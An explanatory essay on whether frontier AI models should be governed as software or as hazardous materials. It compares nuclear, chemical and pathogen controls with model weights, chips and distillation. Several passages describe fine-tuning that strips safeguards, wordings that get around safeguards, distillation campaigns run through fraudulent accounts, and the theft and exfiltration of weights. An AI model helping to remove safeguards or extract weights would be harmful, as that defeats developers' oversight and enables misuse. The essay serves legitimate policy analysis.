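# Should AI Models Be Governed as Software or as Hazardous Materials? What Each Classification Means for Controlling Their Spread

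## What does it mean to call a model software or a hazardous material?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. It consists of one or more files, which people can copy, store and send abroad like other software. Some of the most capable models, known as frontier models, also have abilities that governments have long tried to keep from people who might misuse them. They can find unknown security holes in widely used programs, and their developers cannot always rule out that they would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

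Lawmakers can draw on existing practice for either classification. If models are classified as software, they circulate freely by default and the law targets harmful use. If they are classified as hazardous materials, anyone who wants to hold or transfer a dangerous model needs permission first, as with listed pathogens or fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). The choice became practical in 2026, when an export order in June applied to a model that was already running and a dispute over open weights followed in July.

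### Training, weights and access

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers it learns in training. The developer gives the model a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to some objective. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text called tokens, and there are trillions of them, according to the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

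Running a finished model is a separate step, in which the weights stay fixed and the computer calculates an answer from the user's input. One answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a popular model has to produce a great many. Both steps need this computing power, known as compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips, so a country or company with more chips can train better models and run more copies of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the number of copies matters for security, because a million automated hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand.

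A model consists of its weights, an architecture (the layout of the calculation), and code to carry it out. The weights are the expensive part, and anyone who has them and the code has a working model without having paid to train it.

Many developers therefore keep their weights private. A closed model of this kind runs on the developer's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or take the model down. Users do find wordings that get around the safeguards, but the developer can still respond.

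Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own or rented machines, and modify them. A hospital can therefore use the model without sending patient data to another company, but the developer cannot see what users do with it. The developer also cannot take the model back, because people who already have the file can still share it by other means after hosting sites remove it. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could shut it down.

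People often call open-weight models "open source", which is inexact. Open-source software comes with everything needed to inspect and rebuild it, but developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and much of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Users can therefore alter such a model but not reproduce it from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also doubt that licence terms give much protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

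Fine-tuning is one of two techniques that let people build on a model somebody else paid for. It changes a finished model's behavior through further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. A user can fine-tune a model to handle a neglected language or to remove the developer's safeguards.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. This requires a large enough supply of the original model's outputs, but not access to its weights.

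### Four ways for a capability to spread

Proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* uses the term for rapid spread through free access, leaks or theft. A capability can also spread when a rival copies it or works it out alone, so the four routes are release, theft, imitation and independent development.

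Mixtral is an example of release. The standard example of theft, or at least leakage, is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A month later, researchers at Stanford showed that imitating a model could be cheap. They fine-tuned LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. They soon took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed available.

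Independent development is harder for outsiders to identify, because a rival's model may also be partly the result of distillation. A plausible example is from early 2025, when OpenAI announced closed models and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced open-weight models of comparable ability.

A ban on publishing weights would prevent only deliberate release. Better security at the developer's data centres guards against theft, and limits on bulk querying slow attempts to imitate the model. None of these measures would stop a rival from training a model from scratch. Preventing that would require controlling the chips.

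### Two default rules

People may share software unless a particular use of it is unlawful. Nobody needs a licence to write a program or give it to a friend, and a person who breaks into a bank's computers commits a crime whatever tool they used. The state mostly acts against wrongdoers after the fact. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, takes this position on AI. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he urged governments to rely on existing laws instead of new AI regulation.

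Unlike software, hazardous materials require permission by default. Anyone who holds or moves them without it commits an offence, even if no harm follows. American law has also applied this rule to information. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which certain nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and however they did so. The doctrine is an extreme case, but it shows that consisting of information does not by itself exempt a model from a permission rule.

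One test result shows how much the default matters. Anthropic evaluated one of its models and could not rule out that it would significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* starts from this finding and adds that Anthropic was particularly worried about biological weapons. Suppose a developer with the same result wanted to publish the weights.

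If a model is classified as software, its developer can release it immediately. Anyone who wants to stop the release has to show that it would do harm. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The NTIA's version is demanding because it counts a risk only if open weights make it greater than hosted access would, if search engines and less capable models do not pose it equally, and if the new weights add to the risk from weights already in circulation. Objectors will seldom have that evidence in time, because researchers do most of their testing on models that have already been released. The NTIA concedes that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only once the weights are public and nobody can recall them.

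Under the hazardous-material classification, the developer must apply before publishing and show either that the model does not give this kind of help or that its safeguards would survive fine-tuning by strangers. The application fails if the developer can only say that it could not rule out such help. The restrictions also apply to the public, so a student who downloaded the weights out of curiosity possesses them illegally, even though the software default allows it.

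The same inconclusive test result counts against whichever side carries the burden of proof. If developers need permission to release a model, useful models can be kept from people indefinitely, because no set of tests will establish that a general-purpose model can never help anyone do harm, and a regulator who insisted on such proof would license nothing. A rule that allows release by default can let out a dangerous model that nobody can recall. That mistake is much less serious for a closed model, whose developer can cut off access the next day, and this is a large part of why the argument over classification centres on open weights.

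### Dangerous, containable, or both

People who compare models to weapons usually claim both that models are as dangerous as weapons and that governments can contain them the same way. The two claims are easy to confuse because nuclear weapons are both dangerous and, to a fair degree, containable. But a weapon can be dangerous without being containable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* credits whatever success nonproliferation has had to a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons depend on. If equally destructive bombs were easy to make from sand, the case for controlling them would be just as strong, but the controls would fail.

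Models might turn out to be dangerous but hard to control. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* considers a terrorist group that runs a cheap, capable model on its own hardware. No cloud company would notice the misuse, nobody could enforce the safeguards, and no inspector could verify what the model is for. Because it takes this danger seriously, the article concludes that an approach built on nuclear verification is no longer enough.

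Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds much the same pair of views. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre) quotes him comparing the open-sourcing of big models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American electronics chain. He also said that slowing the global proliferation of AI was no longer feasible because the economic incentives to speed up were too strong. He opposes open weights on narrower grounds than a belief that AI can be contained. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports a talk in which he called the practice "crazy" because cyber criminals can take the weights and fine-tune them for attacks. Buntz adds that training a large model can cost more than $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could pay.

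The reverse combination, containable but not very dangerous, is common. A company may guard the weights of its customer-service chatbot well for commercial reasons, though a leak would hurt only its shareholders. The machines that print the finest chips with extreme ultraviolet light cannot injure anyone the way a weapon does, yet export controls have kept them from Chinese manufacturers. Patel blames this for China's lag in chipmaking.

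The right policy depends on whether models are dangerous and whether they can be contained. If they are dangerous and containable, licensing makes sense. If they are dangerous and will spread regardless, licensing can at most delay their spread, and policy must also make use of the delay. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues for using "adaptation buffers", the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its widespread availability, to strengthen society's defences. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) favours rules of conduct, noting that in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi could not stop each other's countries from acquiring cyberweapons but did pledge not to use them to steal intellectual property. If models are containable but pose no great threat, they don't justify a regime like the one for nuclear weapons, which took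 an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and on occasion military confrontation.

### Who uses which comparison

The best-known weapons comparison is about chips. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that selling AI chips to China is "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that an American firm made the missile casings. He had used the milder wording "a bit like" at Davos on 20 January, in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The essay argues that the danger can be contained. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and puts China several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity.

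Amodei is more moderate about models themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he says the best analogy for now is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed or made. He wants testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block releases. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and might then need tougher measures.

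Huang rejects the weapons comparison for two reasons. The first is that sellers cannot keep the chips from China, because China already makes its own. When Patel put Amodei's line to him in April 2026, Huang called it "lunacy", and when Patel compared the chips to enriched uranium, he answered that Nvidia sells a chip, and "a chip that they can make themselves". The second is that graphics processors are not dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are. He told students at Stanford that a billion people own Nvidia's processors and that he recommends them to his own family, which he would not do with atomic bombs, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

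The argument from danger is the weaker of the two. Radioactive material needs controls in bulk even though many households own a smoke detector containing a speck of americium, and a data centre full of processors differs from a gaming computer in a similar way. The argument from containability is more serious. Patel replied that containment need not be all or nothing, because Nvidia's chips are better than Chinese ones, founders of Chinese AI companies say a lack of compute holds them back, and any extra compute helps. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and which Anthropic was holding back while companies patched them. In his view, an American lead in compute had given the companies time to do this. Huang agreed that it would be bad for Chinese companies to reach the next such model first, but maintained that China already had all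 the compute it needed to build one.

Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells access to closed models. So do some of the people who argue about weights. Yann LeCun said that "the future has to be open source" while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* contrasts this remark with the view of Lessig, a Harvard law professor who was representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers. Lessig thinks current models are unlikely to pose a significant risk, but he rejects the argument that openness will make later ones safer because it made software safer. He objects that nobody tried to protect the world from nuclear war by giving every country a bomb.

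## Does a model share the features that make nuclear, chemical and biological controls work?

A rule requiring permission to hold a dangerous material works only if officials can find out who has it. International inspectors check holdings of nuclear material and toxic chemicals, and American officials check holdings of the most dangerous pathogens. These checks all rely on physical properties of the material, and a file of model weights has few of them. The chips that train and run models have more, so many proposals for a nuclear-style regime for AI focus on hardware.

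### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the members who made this promise do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. These checks, called safeguards, are largely bookkeeping, and an IAEA glossary describes the steps.

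A country first declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. The operator of each site splits it into accounting zones called material balance areas, records whatever crosses a zone's boundary, and periodically measures everything inside. A national authority passes the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors take their own measurements and rely on seals and cameras between visits. At the end of each period the operator works out a balance:

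material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should now hold 110 kg. If the count comes to 108 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but the gap could also come from inexact measurements or material stuck in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the uncertainty of the measurements. A 2 kg gap is unremarkable if the uncertainty is 1.5 kg, but the operator would need to explain it if the uncertainty were 0.2 kg.

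The IAEA uses "significant quantities" to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a nuclear explosive, after allowing for manufacturing losses. It is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Inspectors have to return before anyone could have diverted a significant quantity unnoticed, so the figure also determines how often they come. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect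 a diversion within one month, as the IAEA reminded Iran in July 2025.

The method has limits even for plutonium. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors also need access to the material. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA's director general was still asking for access to enriched uranium "whose status needs urgently to be addressed". But he knew the type and weight of the uranium he was asking for.

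### Chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers substances that ordinary factories use in thousands of tonnes. It bans toxic chemicals as weapons but allows the same chemicals for peaceful purposes if the type and amount fit the purpose. Three lists, called schedules, determine what members have to declare.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside war, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and is one step away from mustard gas. For most Schedule 2 precursors, a plant must declare itself if it handles more than a tonne a year. Schedule 3 contains bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War gas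 that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The threshold for these is 30 tonnes. Inspectors visit declared plants to compare the records with the equipment and to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Members may not sell anything on the first two schedules to countries outside the treaty.

Under these rules, quantity is evidence of intent. A laboratory can explain a few grams of sarin, but no research programme needs ten tonnes. This test works better against armies than against small groups. In 1995, before the convention took effect, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with only a few litres of sarin, made from ingredients it had bought through front companies. The lists can also be out of date. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, a year after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury,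 although the general ban already covered them.

### Select agents

In the United States, nobody may possess certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents, without registering with a federal programme run jointly by the health and agriculture departments. Select agents include Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The FBI vets each person who will have access to them. A registered laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval before sending a sample to another registered laboratory, and report any theft or loss immediately. Fewer than 300 organisations are registered.

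The rules treat toxins and living organisms differently. A researcher may keep up to a gram of ricin, a poison from castor beans, without registering. The rules make no such allowance for a listed bacterium or virus, because anyone with the right skills can grow a large stock from a trace. For organisms, the programme therefore controls people and buildings rather than quantities.

This leaves it weak against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax spores posted to American journalists and senators in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, and that he had grown them from a flask in his care. Investigators identified the flask by spending years comparing mutations in the posted spores with samples from laboratories, not by noticing that material was missing. A National Academies panel later judged that the genetic evidence was consistent with the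 spores having come from the flask but did not prove it.

### Five features, tested on AI

Nuclear, chemical and biological controls rely to different degrees on five features of the material. It is scarce, so most people cannot get it without help. Its danger grows with the amount, so officials can set thresholds. It can be detected from its radiation or chemistry, or from the plant that makes it. Few producers make it. A holder who loses some has less than before, so an audit can find the loss. Plutonium has all five features. With cultured pathogens, the amount held is not a meaningful measure of danger, and the holder may have no less after someone takes a sample.

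| Feature | Model weights | AI chips | Large training runs | Research know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Only until someone publishes or leaks a copy | Yes, for the best chips | Yes, few organisations can pay for one | Weak, since papers and staff carry it |
| Physical quantity | No, one copy is enough | Yes, in units | Yes, in calculations and electricity | No |
| Detectability | Poor, apart from traffic when somebody copies them | Moderate for large clusters, poor for single servers | Good for the largest sites | Poor |
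| Few producers | At the frontier, with more close behind | Yes, fewer than for nuclear equipment | Yes | No |
| Loss to the holder | None | Yes | A run ties up chips, but its result can be copied | None |

Klyman and Piliero point to another advantage of nuclear controls. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so those two steps are a fairly clear sign of military intent. The United States relies on this distinction in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. A model has no setting that separates peaceful from harmful use. The same system that proposes drug compounds could help someone make a neurotoxin. Phosgene also has both peaceful and harmful uses, and chemical inspectors distinguish them by looking at amounts. That method doesn't work for a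 model, because one copy is enough for either use.

### Copying a model and diverting plutonium

A recent model shows how much difference the missing features make. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, stored at 4 bits each. The time needed to copy it over a fast 10-gigabit connection follows from that:

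2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

The published files are somewhat larger, at about 1.56 terabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that the format stores extra scaling numbers for each block of weights, and that the model also has components such as an image reader. At full speed the transfer would take 21 minutes. Hyperstack's download took about 32 minutes and produced four complete copies, because four machines fetched the files at once. One copy would fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive.

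Eight kilograms of plutonium is also small, at less than half a litre. A thief at a plant under safeguards would have to get it past seals, cameras and radiation monitors. The thief would have to carry it in separate parcels, because that much metal in one lump can start a chain reaction if water or another material that reflects neutrons surrounds it. The plant would be 8 kg short at its next inventory. The thief would still need to build a weapon, and would have enough plutonium for one or two.

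Copying a model leaves the original in place. If an inspector applied the nuclear material balance to model weights, the unaccounted-for amount would be zero both before and after a theft, however many copies were taken. Recovery is also harder to confirm, because police can weigh seized plutonium to check that they have all 8 kg that was stolen, but they have no way to know whether a seized drive holds the only stolen copy of a model.

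The remaining evidence is the transfer itself, since 1.56 terabytes leaving a secure network in 21 minutes is conspicuous. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about 35 hours, giving security staff that long to notice it. This is a real protection for closed models, but if staff miss the transfer, no later inventory will reveal the theft.

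A copy of a model is useful only with the hardware to run it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used program for running models, reports that the model barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the B200. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. Users have also run it on older chips. One reported on Moonshot AI's download page that it ran on 16 H200s, and Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s at $64 an hour. A home computer can't run the model, but a small company or a modestly funded criminal group could afford to.

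### Why pathogens are a closer comparison

A pathogen, like a model, can be reproduced without using up the original. One culture can supply many laboratories, a theft may leave nothing missing, and a stock isn't safe just because it is small. Regulators responded by registering holders, vetting staff and approving transfers. The same approach to AI would mean licensing developers, checking the backgrounds of people with access to weights, and requiring permission before weights move to another site. The anthrax letters suggest that a vetted insider could still take a copy.

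Some viruses can also now be built from published genetic sequences. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, officially hold smallpox virus, but its genome has been public for decades. In 2017 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. The select agent rules restrict samples of smallpox and genetic material that could produce the virus, but not the published sequence. Restricting the physical material still has some value, because turning a sequence into a live virus takes trained virologists and a laboratory. A published model file, however, is already the finished product, and a user only has to add computing power, which anyone can rent.

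Models are easier to control than pathogens in two respects. A contagious virus spreads from person to person on its own, while a model does nothing until someone runs it. Controlling the hardware is therefore a second way to intervene after a leak, with no real counterpart in an epidemic. Frontier weights also come only from training runs, whereas anthrax lives in soil and Ebola in wild animals.

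In other respects the comparison makes models look easier to control than they are. Copying a culture takes days and skill, the organism can die or mutate, and somebody has to carry the vial, whereas a person can copy a file of weights exactly and send it abroad over the internet. A laboratory can identify a listed pathogen by sequencing it, because the list names organisms, but finding out what a model can do requires running tests, and fine-tuning can change its abilities afterwards. Only a few hundred organisations have any reason to hold select agents, while popular models have millions of users, so the same licensing system would impose far greater costs.

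### Chips as the fissile material

Many researchers who look to nuclear history for lessons have come to favour controlling hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works and found repeated doubts that inspectors could verify software, and a shift towards governing chips as the nuclear regime governs uranium and plutonium. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes a much-cited 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, which calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find large clusters, sellers can refuse a buyer, and officials can count the chips. Stealing chips also leaves the owner with fewer of them.

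The production of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. In response to critics who say that inspectors cannot safeguard intangible software, he argues that training a model is a physical process, which he compares to enriching uranium in centrifuges. He calculated that if past trends continued, a frontier run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as an H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Inspectors could hardly miss a site of that size, though they would find it harder to tell what it was computing. Belfield concedes that the argument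 weakens if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread a run over many smaller sites.

Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues themselves acknowledge limits to the comparison. The release of trained weights has no nuclear equivalent, and chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. Smugglers have taken advantage of this. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or more than 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

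A more basic difficulty is defining a significant quantity of chips. The IAEA still uses the uranium figures from its first glossary, in 1980, because the physics of a bomb has not changed. But Kimi K3 needed 32 chips of one Nvidia generation and only eight of a later one. Better software also keeps reducing the number of chips needed. Moonshot AI says its new design turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, and Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. A threshold in chips would therefore need constant revision, mostly downwards.

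The threshold also depends on what the regime is trying to prevent. Inspectors could ignore everything smaller than a large data centre if the aim were only to stop unlicensed training at the frontier. To stop people from running a model whose weights are already public, they would have to track clusters of 32 chips or fewer. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 would use more than half a million times as many chips. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on quantities of a few hundred kilograms because few people have any plutonium, whereas clusters of 32 chips are ordinary business equipment.

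I would therefore limit the fissile-material comparison to chips in bulk and to the training runs that need them.

### Know-how

Secrecy about methods was already the weakest part of nuclear control. Hatz reports a study by Toby Ord of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite its extraordinary security, and Ord concludes that even an AI laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas and that rivals would stay close behind. Control over material delayed the Soviet Union where secrecy had not, because the country still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium before it could test a bomb in 1949.

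AI methods circulate much more freely, often on purpose. Moonshot AI released the code for one of Kimi K3's central calculations, and the vLLM team adapted it. An outside programmer then published a faster version, and within a day the team had checked the improvement on newer chips. All of them were trying to help others run the model. A rule against sharing know-how would have to stop this kind of work across many countries, and it would still not cover what engineers remember when they change employers.

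### Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known plan to apply nuclear thinking to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It combines deterrence, economic and military competitiveness, and nonproliferation. Under deterrence, rival states would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

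"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes three kinds of nonproliferation controls. Governments would track advanced chips and keep them from rogue actors, much as they do with fissile material. Developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse into their models. The proposal does not require the United States and China to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The paper argues that the great powers would have a similar shared interest in keeping catastrophic tools from terrorists.

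This approach avoids the common mistake of trying to keep AI from China altogether. It also fits the evidence on chips better than a scheme that relied on inspecting files. A terrorist group cannot manufacture advanced chips and could not hide a frontier training run, but once a capable model is public, it doesn't need to do either. It needs a few dozen chips for a few hours, which it can rent through a front company, much as Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals. Tracking exports would not catch that, though a cloud provider that checked its customers might.

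Securing weights helps only with models whose developers want to keep them private. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models when it was released, so securing those models' weights may still have kept the most dangerous abilities out of general reach. But the size of that gap depends on companies and governments that never agreed to the strategy. The strategy needs China to restrain its own developers as well as keep chips away from terrorists, and restraining developers is a much larger demand.

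Nuclear history is only partly encouraging. Hatz summarises work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues on two attempts at control. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but Moscow rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT came two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping further spread. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar bargain on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. Others object that a club of advanced states would entrench the gap between countries with chips and countries without them. States without nuclear weapons have long made a similar complaint about the NPT.

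Gomes makes a different argument against restricting open-weight models in general. He argues that if poorer countries and ordinary companies lose legal access, they will turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can supervise them. His evidence is suggestive but only loosely related to weapons. In one survey, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned public AI tools. This shows that people break office rules, but it is little evidence of whether a terrorist group could replace a cluster it had been refused. His argument is stronger for countries than for terrorists. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips, so for many of the others, downloading a model is the most realistic way to have one they control.

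Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics who dismiss it because the technologies differ. In this view, the comparison is valuable mostly for purposes other than copying institutions. It provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed arrangements, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This fairly describes how the 43 works in the review use the comparison, but the review selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so their writers had presumably already decided that it had some to offer. A comparison can also help people think and still be a poor basis for a licensing law. Legislators who want to copy the nuclear accounting rules need something they can count, and the countable parts of an AI system are its chips.

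## How long can a closed model be kept from spreading?

A model's capabilities can spread even if its developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can steal the weights, distil the model by training another on its answers, or develop an equally capable model. In July 2026, government testers in Britain and the United States estimated that the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind comparable closed ones. Keeping a model closed therefore delays the spread of its capabilities, and the case for doing so depends on how long the delay lasts and who can make use of it.

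### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for how well a laboratory protects its weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
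| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The higher levels also make research less convenient, because they restrict researchers' access to the weights to make leaks harder.

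Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, including limits on outgoing traffic, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, which is roughly SL3, but not the most sophisticated state operations. Outsiders would find it hard to judge how much further the laboratories had got by late 2026, since a detailed account of a company's defences would also help attackers.

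Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies do not have the weights of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic says that in the summer of 2026 several of them were sending Claude millions of requests through fake accounts, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had the weights. An intelligence service could still have a stolen copy that it has not shared with its country's companies.

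Theft is the route with no minimum delay. A spy who copied a model before its launch would have it earlier than paying customers, with all its abilities.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Answers are most useful when they include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because a student that is given only the result has to find the method itself. Developers have responded by hiding or summarising the reasoning. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, Google probably stopped showing users how its Gemini models reason in order to make distillation harder.

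The student keeps its own weights and architecture, so a weak student will not reproduce everything a strong teacher can do. But Anthropic (2026) reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the teacher's answers contain little about either. It adds that the teacher's safeguards do not transfer. Some of them are separate programs that screen requests on the developer's servers, so distillation does not copy them.

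Safeguards can still make an ability harder to extract. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai, tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. A developer can therefore largely prevent distillation of its most dangerous model by withholding it from the public, but it loses most of the customers who would have paid for it.

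### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

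In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the numbers cannot be added. If Anthropic counted in the same way both times, more than 120 million of the exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June. Alternatively, its investigators may have later traced traffic to Alibaba that they had missed. Either way, the campaign continued into July, after Anthropic had detected it.

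Anthropic's September figures for other companies cover different lengths of time. Moonshot AI's 23 million exchanges over three months average about 250,000 a day, while DeepSeek's 12.1 million over two weeks average about 860,000. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million a day. Only part of this traffic was material for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had also been secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already extracted.

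The US government has endorsed the accusation and gone further. In a joint September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement to it. Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the June allegations by telling the state-owned Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

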